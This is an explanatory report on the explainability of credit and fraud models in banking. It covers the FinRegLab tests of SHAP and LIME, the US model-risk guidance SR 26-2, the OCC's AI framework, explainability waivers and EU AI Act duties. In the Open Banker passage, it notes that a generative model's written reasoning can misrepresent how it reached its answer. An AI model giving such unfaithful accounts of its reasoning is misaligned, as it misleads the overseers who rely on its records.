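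Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Blattner and colleagues do not reveal which company achieved which result. They also ran open-source versions of SHAP and LIME themselves. Counting these, they compared nine tools for explaining refusals, six based on SHAP and three on LIME.

Four of the SHAP tools chose the factors with the largest positive values, which raised the applicant's risk the most. The other two chose the factors with the largest values in either direction, so they could list a factor that counted in the applicant's favour.

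### Did the named factors matter?

The team drew 3,000 applicants to whom the XGBoost model gave a default risk above 10%, and treated them as refused. For each one, a tool had to name four factors behind the refusal, because notices typically give about four reasons. Two tests then measured fidelity, which is how well the explanations matched the model.

The first test compared applicants who were similar on the factors a tool named. Suppose a tool attributes an applicant's refusal to her card use, two kinds of late payment and her recent applications for credit. The researchers found the person most similar to her on those four factors and checked whether the model would refuse him too. If the model approved him, something else must have mattered in her case.

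In the second test, the researchers improved the four factors, staying within the range of values in the data, and recorded how far her predicted risk fell. They repeated both tests with four random factors. The table gives averages, and the SHAP column covers only the four tools that used the largest positive values.

| | SHAP | LIME | Random factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complex models** | | | |
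| Neighbours approved (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Change in predicted risk | −4 points | +1 point | 0 points |
| Applicants approved after the change | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| **Logistic regression** | | | |
| Neighbours approved (lower is better) | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Change in predicted risk | −7 points | −12 points | +1 point |
| Applicants approved after the change | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, these SHAP tools clearly found factors that mattered, while LIME did little better than chance. One LIME tool did worse than chance, with 42% of neighbours approved. Improving the factors that LIME named slightly raised the predicted risk on average.

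Results for the logistic regression were more mixed. SHAP did better on the neighbour test, but LIME did better on the second test, perhaps because LIME fits a straight-line formula and a logistic regression is close to one. This is a practical example of the conflict between fidelity measures that Shanklin and colleagues proved in theory. A lender could make either method look better by choosing which test to report.

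How a lender uses SHAP also matters. On the complex models, up to 24% of neighbours were approved with the two SHAP tools that ignored the direction of the effect, compared with at most 6% with the other four SHAP tools. Two of the three LIME tools also ignored direction, which may have hurt their results. But that cannot explain the whole gap between LIME and SHAP, because even the best LIME tool had 20% of its neighbours approved.

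A tool could pass the neighbour test by naming a factor that merely accompanies the real one, because people who match on card use will often match on balances and credit limits as well. To check for this, the researchers replaced each named factor with the input most closely correlated with it and repeated the second test. The four better SHAP tools passed, since changing the factors they named lowered the risk more than changing the substitutes did. The LIME tools passed in just over half of the comparisons on complex models.

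The four factors identified by even the best tool explained only part of a decision. After the researchers improved those four factors, the complex models still refused at least 85% of the applicants. Some applicants were far above the cut-off, and a model with 652 inputs gives little weight to most of those inputs. A notice with four reasons can therefore be accurate but omit most of what the model used.

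### Did the tools agree?

Blattner and colleagues use "consistency" for whether different tools name the same factors, which is separate from the stability of any one tool.

For the same applicant, the four-factor lists from two of the better SHAP tools had an average of 2.4 factors in common on the logistic regression and 1.8 on the complex models. The lists from the LIME tools had 1.1 and 0.3 in common, respectively. An applicant refused credit under a complex model could therefore receive lists from two good tools with fewer than half of the reasons in common.

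Some of this disagreement is superficial. One tool may identify mortgage payments 30 days late while another identifies payments 60 days late, and a notice could cover both with one phrase. Blattner and colleagues sorted the inputs into broader groups and concluded that this removed much of the disagreement among the better tools.

Their figures support this more strongly for the model as a whole than for individual refusals. When SHAP tools listed the ten most important factors across all applicants, grouping the inputs into 14 categories raised agreement on the complex models from 2.7 to 8 out of ten. For refusals, the same grouping raised it only from 1.8 to about 2.3 out of four. Grouping the inputs into just four types of loan product raised it to 3.1, but agreement means little with so few categories. With those four types, the average across all pairs of tools, good and bad, was 3.5.

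Krishna and colleagues (2022) had already named this pattern in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They found that leading explanation methods often disagreed about the same prediction, and that users often relied on improvised rules to decide which to believe. The fidelity tests offer a better way to choose. They can eliminate a poor tool, but they still leave several good ones that give different reasons.

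A supervisor also cannot use one lender's model to check another lender's reasons. When the better SHAP tools explained the same applicants under XGBoost and under the large neural network, only about 30% of the factors matched. The tools may have been right both times, because two models of similar accuracy can rely on different patterns in the data.

### From the reasons to a way of getting approved

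The study's usability test for refusals went further than US law requires. It asked the companies to find changes, ideally no more than four, that each of the 3,000 applicants could make within a year to get approved. The researchers made those changes in the data and ran the models again.

For the logistic regression, the suggestions would have got 80% of applicants approved, with an average of eight changes each. This fell to 36% for XGBoost, with 62 changes, and 27% for the large neural network, with 137 changes. One tool reached 98% on XGBoost, but it needed an average of 235 changes per applicant, and 28% of those were larger than any the researchers had seen over a year in the data. The least successful tool on XGBoost suggested four changes and would have got 7% of applicants approved.

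These figures may be too pessimistic or too optimistic because the companies did not know which factors tend to move together. Someone who pays down one card will usually improve several factors at once, which would make approval easier than in the test. But she might take out a personal loan to do it, which would make approval harder.

The suggested changes also overlapped little with the reasons for refusal. On the complex models, a company's list of reasons and its list of changes typically shared one factor, and for over a third of applicants they shared none. Two companies' suggestions for the same applicant usually had nothing in common. Useful counterfactuals therefore seem much harder to produce for a model with hundreds of inputs.

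### Groups of applicants and whole models

The study also tested how well the tools could explain why the models approved fewer minority applicants. The credit records did not include race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses, and compared Black and Hispanic applicants with non-Hispanic white ones. Each tool identified ten factors behind the approval gap. If a tool identified bankruptcies, for example, the researchers rebalanced the data so that bankruptcies were equally common in both groups, and measured how much the gap shrank.

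The researchers measured the approval gap by dividing the minority approval rate by the majority rate. With XGBoost, equalising one factor named by a tool raised this ratio by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for a random factor. The best tools combined how much each input mattered to the model with how closely it was linked to race. This time, LIME was good enough as the measure of importance. The three tools that did not measure importance did worse than random selection in about four out of five comparisons.

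Knowing the causes of a gap did not give lenders an easy way to close it. Two companies recommended removing the factors they had named as causes and retraining the model. This often made the model much less accurate without making it much fairer, as Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) had also reported in a workshop paper. A likely reason is that the remaining inputs carry much of the same information as the removed ones.

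Automated searches, which tested many versions of a model for both accuracy and fairness, did better. With a cut-off of 20% predicted risk, the original XGBoost models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of other applicants. The fairest versions from three searches raised the minority approval rate by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, but they also approved more people who later defaulted. To find out whether a lender could have used a fairer model, a supervisor should therefore ask to see the alternatives the lender tried, because a list of factors will not show this.

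For whole models, the SHAP tools did well in 14 of 16 cases, beating both random factors and closely correlated ones. Both failures involved XGBoost, though four other SHAP tools succeeded on it. Blattner and colleagues advise testing each version of SHAP before use, because different software and data samples can change the results.

They also ran the models on applicants from 2010 and 2015 and found no sign that simple models lost less accuracy when the period changed. On the same 100-point scale as the accuracy figures above, the simple models lost 1.7 points and the others lost 1.4. But the economic changes in this data were mild, so the result is little guide to how either kind would perform in a severe recession.

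### The tool makers' reply

Zest AI, one of the seven companies, sells credit models and explanations based on Shapley values. Its *Model Explainability* (2025) calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way" to explain how machine-learning models make decisions. The company agrees with critics that LIME is inaccurate. It also rejects removing one input at a time, because this misses the combined effects of inputs.

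The company mainly argues that its own methods analyse the model directly, whereas LIME builds and explains an approximation. If so, the CFPB's warning about explanations that only approximate a model would not apply to the company's methods. The company also argues that "interpretable" credit models are less readable than their supporters suggest, because the models may have dozens of inputs, including ratios, and lenders already use computers to work out the reasons for refusals.

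Zest AI has a commercial interest in this argument, but parts of it are sound. An exact Shapley calculation uses the real model, although its result still depends on the comparison group. The company also cites the FinRegLab study and says that no other approach performed better. That is true for the neighbour test, where the best SHAP tool had only 3% of neighbours approved on both the logistic regression and the complex models. But LIME did better on the second test of the logistic regression.

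Zest AI has since extended the study's method. Blattner and colleagues could not test how lenders combine inputs into stated reasons, because the credit bureau had hidden the names of some inputs. Zest AI replaces all the inputs behind a stated reason with values typical of approved borrowers, which tests something closer to what applicants receive. Zest AI says the results confirm that its reasons are accurate, but it designed and ran the test and sells the product.

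### Ranking the methods against the EU AI Act

In their 2026 assessment, Sovrano and colleagues started from the law and scored ten explanation methods against three sets of duties in the EU's AI Act: technical documentation, instructions for the companies that use a system, and explanations for people affected by a decision. For each set, a legal expert identified the properties an explanation needs, such as stability. A method's score is an average of its ratings on those properties, in which mandatory properties count fully and optional or partial ones count less.

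SHAP ranked first overall for all three sets of duties, with scores of 0.76 for documentation, 0.84 for instructions and 0.80 for individual explanations. LIME was not in the top three for any of them. The assessment excluded LIME and counterfactuals from the documentation ranking because they explain single cases, whereas the documentation has to describe the whole system.

This ranking adds little independent evidence that SHAP works, because the ratings are judgements. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for initial ratings and then revised every one. They found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the ranking, but this check did not vary the ratings. One rating per method also cannot capture differences like those FinRegLab found between versions of SHAP. The assessment is more useful for its interpretation of the duties, under which affected people should get short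 explanations and the technical file should contain detailed ones.

### What a supervisor has to check

Unlike the companies in the FinRegLab study, a lender under investigation may not want its explanations to pass the tests. Bordt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this difference is decisive, because when the two sides' interests conflict, the side that provides the explanation can choose the one that suits it, and post hoc explanations are too ambiguous for the other side to prove it wrong. They conclude that such explanations cannot achieve the transparency that the law is meant to ensure.

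The FinRegLab results give this argument some support. If good tools share fewer than half of their reasons, a lender could try several and send the supervisor the least damaging list. The tests should rule out a list of irrelevant factors, but that only helps if someone other than the lender runs them. A model's owner can also obtain harmless-looking explanations for a discriminatory model.

A supervisor therefore needs to test the model as well as read the explanations. It should choose the cases itself from real applications and run them through the lender's actual model, using the version and settings recorded for the day of the decision. It can then change the factors named in the explanation and see whether the score moves, and do the same with random and closely correlated factors for comparison. It should run more than one kind of test, because the ranking of SHAP and LIME on the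 logistic regression reversed from one test to another.

The lender should also have to choose its explanation method, settings and comparison group in advance and use them for every applicant, so that it cannot pick a convenient method after a complaint. The supervisor could recalculate a sample of the explanations and ask the lender to justify any change of method.

To look for discrimination, a supervisor should compare the model's decisions across groups directly, regardless of what the explanations show. Blattner and colleagues also mention running invented groups of applicants through a model before a lender starts using it, though they did not try this. If the decisions reveal a gap between groups, explanations would still help by suggesting which inputs to investigate.

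## Bank examination: from the 2011 model guidance to the 2026 framework

US banks do most of the testing of their own models, and examiners from supervisory agencies judge whether that testing was good enough. This is partly because examiners have limited time. According to an article from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, an examination can occupy a team of up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks. The team requests information, interprets the bank's answers, follows up, and drafts and redrafts its reports. A large bank can have hundreds of models, and a team of that size could not rebuild and test them all in that time.

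Three federal agencies share the work of examining banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. For 15 years their main guidance on model risk was a 2011 document usually called SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Model risk is the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because it relied on a model's output. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This definition excludes fixed rules, such as holding every foreign payment above $5,000.

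### Following a fraud model through a bank's checks

A hypothetical bank has $60 billion in assets and a new model that scores card payments for fraud. The model combines several hundred decision trees and uses 300 inputs, such as the amount, the type of shop and the distance from the customer's last purchase. The bank handles 10 million card payments a month, of which about 10,000 are fraudulent. Each month, it holds the 20,000 highest-scoring payments until the customers confirm them.

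The examiner can start with the inventory, the bank's list of its models. The entry for this one gives its owner, version, purpose, known limits and risk rating. Under SR 26-2, the rating depends on features of the model, such as its complexity and data quality, and on how much the bank relies on it and for what. A complex model that affects every card payment should get a high rating, and therefore stricter checks. The inventory can also reveal problems that no test of the model would find, such as misuse, which makes even a sound model risky. For example, another department may have begun using the fraud scores to decide which accounts to close, although nobody designed or tested the model for that.

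The documentation should explain the developers' choices, because an examiner can only ask about the ones they wrote down. Here it records that they trained the model on two years of payments and counted a payment as fraudulent if the customer disputed it within 60 days. Frauds that customers noticed later were labelled as genuine payments, so the model may have learned to let similar ones through.

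The next step is validation, in which people who did not build the model check it. In the developers' tests, the model caught 85% of the fraud in payments that they had kept out of its training data. The validator calculates Shapley values for a sample of payments and finds that the most influential input is whether the shop's code is blank. This puzzles her until she learns that the bank's fraud investigators delete the code when they open a case, so a blank code in the old data was a result of the bank having found fraud. Live payments always have a code, so the input would be useless for detecting fraud in them. The developers remove it and retrain the model, and the share of fraud it catches in tests falls to 62%.

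More tests on old data would not have exposed the fault, because all the old data contained it. The explanation method exposed it, but understanding the result required someone who knew how the investigators worked.

The validator also runs a simpler logistic regression model on the same payments. It catches 55% of the fraud when it holds the same number of payments as the complex model. The complex model therefore stops about 700 more frauds a month, and the bank has to decide whether that justifies using a model that is harder to understand.

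The card division wants to launch before the Christmas shopping season, while the validator wants another month to check the retrained version. The agencies call such objections "effective challenge". The people who raise them need the expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get things changed. A validator whom the head of the card division can ignore lacks that standing, however good her report is. An examiner can ask for examples of objections that led to changes. If the validators have approved every model unchanged, the examiner has reason to doubt that they are challenging anyone.

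SR 26-2 allows a bank with an urgent need to use a model before validation is complete, if it tells the relevant people about the model's limits and adds controls. The invented bank could use the model on a tenth of its payments at first and watch them closely. Internal auditors, if involved, would check that the bank followed its own procedures rather than validate the model again.

After the launch, the bank compares the scores with what happened, a step the agencies call outcomes analysis. This is easier for fraud than for lending. Customers tell the bank whether a held payment was theirs, and they usually dispute the frauds that got through, but a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. In its first three months the model catches about 6,000 frauds a month, close to the 6,200 expected from the tests.

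Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model. The bank has decided in advance to investigate if the monthly figure falls below 5,500. In the eighth month the figure drops to 4,500, because criminals have switched to many small payments. While the developers retrain the model, the bank adds a temporary rule that holds a run of small payments to the same new shop, whatever their scores. The validator then reviews the new version. This process works less well for a model that updates itself every night. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a change to an AI model, so a bank may not know when to repeat its review.

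By the end of the examination, the examiner should know whether the bank understands its model and acts on what it learns. To know why the model held a particular customer's payment, she would still need the log of the payment and a separate explanation of its score.

### What changed in April 2026

The same checks appear in both versions of the guidance, but the agencies loosened many of the terms.

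| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks | No asset threshold | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Common industry practice |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand it | "Adequate" |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
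| Gaps in a bank's practice | Examiners cited them | No criticism for non-compliance alone |

The most relevant change for explainability is in how validators judge a model's design. With a traditional model, they can examine the underlying theory, such as why higher interest rates should lead to more defaults. A model made of several hundred decision trees fitted to past payments has no comparable theory. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now accept that for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than a review of theory. This gives banks a recognised way to validate machine learning models, though the passage is the only reference to interpretability in SR 26-2.

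The word "or" lets a bank choose between interpretability measures and benchmarking. A bank that used interpretability measures on the fraud model would have a good chance of noticing the blank shop codes. A bank that relied on benchmarking might miss them, because a simpler model trained on the same data would use the blank codes too, and both models would appear to perform very well. Benchmarking shows which model performs better, but may not show why. The agencies also do not say which interpretability measures are good enough, although the FinRegLab tests found large differences between tools.

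The $30 billion threshold leaves out most US banks, which are far smaller. The agencies expect these banks to manage their models in ways that suit their size. SR 26-2 may still be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models or does business outside traditional community banking.

The agencies also state that a bank's failure to comply with SR 26-2 will not lead to supervisory criticism, a term that covers the formal findings in which examiners tell a bank to correct something. Under SR 11-7, examiners issued such findings for gaps like missing records of independent validation. The change is smaller than it looks, because guidance of any kind was already unenforceable under rules the agencies adopted in 2021. A footnote also preserves their power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" resulting from poor model risk management.

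This changes what an examiner of the hypothetical bank has to prove. If the bank had never validated its fraud model, an examiner in 2015 could have cited that gap alone. An examiner in 2026 has to argue that the gap is unsafe, perhaps by showing that fraud losses doubled while nobody monitored the model. The case may be easier to make for a credit model, because the law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit.

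Such labels may not affect practice much. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though the agencies had issued it as guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, cites this finding to warn that examiners may keep asking questions that the new text no longer contains.

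### The gap left for generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 covers machine-learning models like the one that scores payments. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. If the invented bank added a language model to summarise each held payment for a fraud analyst, the guidance would apply to the score but not the summary, even though the analyst might trust the summary more. The agencies tell the bank to use its own risk management practices to work out suitable controls for the summary. They also promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI, but that would collect opinions, not give examiners guidance to apply.

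Commentators disagreed about what the exclusion meant. The *American Banker* article on unanswered questions agreed that the old framework did not suit language models, but warned of the danger of removing it without a replacement. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* took the exclusion as a sign that the technology was moving too fast for fixed rules, and stressed that banks' other obligations still applied. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already had tools they could use without waiting for new rules.

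An article in Open Banker, a newsletter on financial policy, proposes that supervisors ask banks to record enough of the steps in a generative model's work for people to oversee it, trace errors to their source and correct them. For the summary tool, that might mean storing the payment data it received, any documents it looked up and each draft it wrote. Regulators would make clear that banks do not have to explain the model's inner workings. Keeping records is more achievable than giving a full explanation, but the article concedes that the records can be incomplete and that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer.

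### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC partly filled the gap seven months later with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework issued on 4 November to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The term "super intelligence" comes from an executive order. The OCC uses it for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with its "promise" and "potential", and not only for machines that surpass people. Greenfield (2022), then the OCC official in charge of operational risk policy, had defined AI for a congressional task force as the use of computational tools for tasks that traditionally needed human analysis. A fraud model would count under either term, but SR 26-2 already covers such models, so the new framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems.

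Its central principle is that controls should depend on what could go wrong. The OCC would have examiners look at the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people supervise it, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

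The framework has sixteen components, and explainability appears in the one on risk rating. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists nine factors that a bank may consider when it rates the risk of a use of AI. They include explainability, whether the bank can reverse a decision, how it affects customers, how sensitive the data is and how independently the system acts.

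Suppose the invented bank replaces its summary tool with an agent that can freeze accounts. A wrongful freeze could leave a customer unable to pay her rent, and the bank may struggle to explain why the agent acted. Both would raise the rating. The bank might respond by requiring an analyst to approve each freeze, which the OCC calls a human in the loop, or by having an analyst watch the agent and step in when necessary, which it calls a human on the loop. Neither would make the agent easier to explain. The framework treats poor explainability as a reason for more control, and the examiner does not have to decide whether the agent is explainable enough to use at all.

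The OCC places another component, "documentation and auditability", in a group it calls "assurance", along with testing, suppliers, and internal audit. This group is meant to provide evidence that a bank's controls continue to work, which is different from explaining an output. To show that an analyst approves each freeze, the bank needs a record of who approved it, when, and what the analyst saw. Under other components, according to Morrison Foerster, a bank may also document what a system is and is not meant to do, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. The bank may also have to manage the data the system creates, including prompts, outputs, and logs.

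With all of this, an examiner reviewing a wrongful freeze could see that the agent read three payments and an old complaint, called the customer high-risk and asked for a freeze, and that an analyst agreed eleven seconds later. The records might not show which of the payments mattered, or whether the agent would have acted without the complaint. But they would show that the analyst had hardly looked at the case, which may be the more important failure.

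The OCC wrote the framework for examiners. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it and that none of it is enforceable. Banks will probably study it anyway, since they can learn from it what an examiner may ask. Much of it describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, which leaves a good deal to each examiner's judgement. The OCC plans regular updates as the technology changes. It prepared the document with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

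### State examiners, and the time available to ask

The OCC's framework applies only to banks the OCC supervises. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group had just published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. This material is optional, like the OCC's framework, but it could have a wide effect because many state-supervised banks are well below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2. Small banks outside the federal guidance may still have to answer a state examiner's questions about their AI.

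Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report, wrote that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI a standing topic in every routine examination. Examiners were asking about higher-risk uses such as lending, checking customers' identities and screening payments against sanctions lists. At that stage the agencies were mainly gathering facts and had not told banks to adopt particular practices.

Examiners may have less opportunity to follow up on the answers. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*, reported that Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, was limiting how many days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee, as part of a broader effort to narrow supervision. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the federal agencies to scrap related recent policies that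 make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because of the growing risks from AI. Limits on time matter especially for opaque models, because an examiner can read a validation report fairly quickly but needs longer to find out that the validator never looked at which inputs the model was using.

### Models that a bank buys

All of these checks are harder when another company built the model, because the supplier may keep its code, data and methods secret. Under SR 26-2 the bank still has to understand the model's design, data and performance, and compare its results with real outcomes. If the supplier adapts the model for the bank, the bank should document and justify the changes.

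Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared how different authorities handle the secrecy. Under the 2011 US guidance, a bank could rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and observing the effect on the output). Japan's financial regulator accepts that validation may have to rely on the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is the strictest and considers a model unfit for use if the bank does not fully understand it.

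Sensitivity analysis would give the invented bank some insight into a fraud model it had bought. The bank could submit the same payment at $40 and at $400, or from a domestic shop and a foreign one, and compare the scores. It could also discover the fault with blank shop codes by submitting a payment without one. But someone would have to think of that test, and a bank that cannot see the model's list of inputs has little reason to.

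The Emirati rule avoids this problem but could exclude many products, including most language models. Few banks can afford to build their own models, and suppliers often do not reveal their training data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that this may confine language models to low-risk work in banking. A rule like Japan's lets banks use more of these products, but the supplier then largely decides how much the bank and its examiner can learn about them.

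### The case for explainability waivers

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues published their paper for the Bank for International Settlements in September 2025, before the US agencies revised their guidance. They argue that authorities should sometimes let banks use models that fall short of explainability standards. They say that many existing guidelines implicitly require explainability. For example, a bank's directors cannot question a model they do not understand, and a validator cannot easily confirm that its design is sound. If supervisors enforced these requirements strictly, many complex models would fail. A lack of explainability also raises a model's risk rating, which brings stricter requirements, so the models that are hardest to explain face the greatest demand for explanation.

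Explanation tools only partly solve the problem, and the paper lists five limits. Explanations can be unfaithful to the model, unstable, or plausible but misleading. There is no generally accepted measure of whether they are correct or complete, and an explanation that holds for one set of data may not hold for a wider population.

That last limit is easy to overlook. If the validator sampled mostly domestic payments, her ranking of the inputs may be wrong for payments made abroad. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that banks may need to use several explanation methods together and set their own standards for each use, with stricter standards where a mistake would do more harm.

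They would also have a bank justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for instance by comparing the two in various scenarios. The supervisor could grant a waiver only if the complex model is "unambiguously and significantly better" and its shortfall in explainability is limited. The supervisor would also consider how risky the use is.

A waiver would come with safeguards. The bank might have to test the model often for stability, sometimes using outside testers, and improve its data controls and human oversight. It might also need a circuit breaker, which stops the model automatically in extreme conditions. If the share of payments held by the invented bank's model suddenly rose from its normal 0.2% to 2%, a circuit breaker could switch the bank back to its old fraud rules before 200,000 customers a month found their cards blocked. For uses that could seriously harm customers or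 the bank, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as it found a serious flaw.

A US bank now needs no waiver from SR 26-2, because failing to follow it has no direct penalty. The proposal is stricter than current US practice in one respect, because it would make the safeguards a condition of using the model. A US examiner can insist on them only if their absence is unsafe or breaks the law.

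### Capital floors

Some banks are allowed to use their own models to estimate how much capital they need. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. A model that understates risk lets a bank hold less capital, which gives the bank an incentive to favor that model. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, warned in 2001 that a bank's credit ratings inspire no confidence if they come from a black box that the bank's own staff do not understand well. At least one large bank, Intesa Sanpaolo of Italy, has nevertheless used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk.

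Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a compromise in which supervisors could allow complex AI models only for certain kinds of risk and lending, or apply a tougher output floor to them. An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement below the result of the standard formula. The current Basel standards set the floor at 72.5% of that result.

Suppose a bank has a single loan portfolio and must hold capital equal to 8% of the portfolio's risk-adjusted value. That value is $10 billion under the standard formula and $6 billion under the bank's AI model. The 85% floor in the table is invented, because the paper does not propose a number.

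| | Risk-adjusted value | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| AI model with no floor | $6 billion | $480 million |
| AI model with the 72.5% floor | $7.25 billion | $580 million |
| AI model with an 85% floor | $8.5 billion | $680 million |
| Standard formula | $10 billion | $800 million |

With the tougher floor, the bank can still hold $120 million less capital than the standard formula requires, so it has a reason to develop the model. The floor also limits the damage if the model is badly wrong. A supervisor can apply a floor without understanding the model, but for the same reason, the floor doesn't reveal the model's errors or protect a borrower whom the model has wrongly rated as risky.

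### Whether complex models predict better

The case for waivers depends on complex models performing clearly better, which is open to dispute. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, a research body, take a different view. The two organisations wrote in a joint 2023 report that complex models may not always predict more accurately than interpretable ones. Cynthia Rudin's argument against opaque models in high-stakes decisions also supports this view.

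The complex credit models in the FinRegLab study were more accurate than the simple ones, but more work on the simple models' inputs might have narrowed the gap. A bank that wants a waiver has no incentive to do that work, because a poorly built simple model makes the complex one look better. A supervisor could reduce the risk of an unfair comparison by asking for a simple model built by a separate team with the same data and a similar amount of time.

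Even an honest comparison of test results can mislead. Before the validator found the blank shop codes, the invented fraud model caught 85% of fraud in tests. A logistic regression that did not use the codes would have caught 55%, so the complex model would have seemed an obvious candidate for a waiver. Yet its apparent advantage came largely from a fault that, before launch, only someone asking how the model worked would have found. Monitoring would have exposed the fault soon after launch, so the safeguards that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose are useful here. They would be less useful for a mortgage model, whose mistakes can take years to appear. Good test performance is therefore a weak substitute for an explanation when the bank must wait a long time for real outcomes.

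Some authorities prefer to limit complexity from the start. A 2023 European Banking Authority report, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, recommends that banks avoid unnecessary complexity. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers could use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. If the invented bank did the same, the logistic regression would decide which payments to hold, and analysts would study the cases where the complex model gave a different result. The bank would stop fewer frauds at first, but might learn enough from those cases to improve the simpler model.

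### Canada, the euro area and tools for examiners

Canada is moving in the opposite direction from the United States. Its banking supervisor's guideline on model risk, E-23, takes effect in May 2027. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. The guideline's 2023 draft, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe it, expected validators to make sure that the people concerned could understand a model. It also expected an AI model to be explainable in terms of how it reached its result. A validator working from that draft could not approve the fraud model based on benchmarking alone, though a US validator perhaps could.

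The European Central Bank's guide to internal models is narrower, because it covers only the models that banks use to calculate capital. Its July 2025 revision added the expectation that banks be able to explain machine-learning models and show that better performance justifies the added complexity. Dutch supervisors have pointed out that the underlying capital rules require a model's results to be "plausible and intuitive", and that AI sometimes produces counterintuitive results that turn out to be better estimates. A bank could therefore have to choose between a more accurate model and one that its supervisor finds believable.

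Whatever the rules, supervisory staff have to read what banks submit. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call for authorities to train their staff, and warn that even inherently interpretable models can be hard to follow. They cite research suggesting that people can keep track of only about seven rules at once, far fewer than a single large decision tree contains. Examiners therefore need to know what a Shapley chart can and cannot establish, and to recognise when a bank has submitted one that does not answer their question.

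Even with training, an examiner would still depend on the bank's own calculations. Project Noor, run by the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, aims to give supervisors their own tools for examining financial firms' AI models. With such tools and access to the invented bank's model, the examiner could recalculate the validator's Shapley values on payments she chose. She could then ask why a blank shop code mattered so much.

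## The EU AI Act: technical files and automatic logs for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets out duties to document, log and explain AI systems in a single law covering many industries. US bank supervisors, by contrast, issue guidance that examiners apply bank by bank. The Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Developers of these systems must prepare a technical file before the first sale and build in automatic logging. Companies that use the systems must keep the logs and may have to explain the system's role in a decision to the people affected.

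### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and EU law requires an outside body to check that product. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive areas including hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and the running of critical infrastructure. The entry on credit scoring covers a model that decides whether to refuse someone a loan, but not one that looks for card fraud, because it makes an exception for fraud detection.

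A developer can argue that its system poses no significant risk despite being on the high-risk list, for instance because it does only a narrow preparatory task. The developer must write down its reasons before selling the system, and the authorities can ask to see them. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exception, so most software that ranks job applicants cannot use it.

The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The amendment made the technical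 file easier for smaller companies to prepare, but did not change the articles on logs, instructions, record retention or the explanation owed to affected people.

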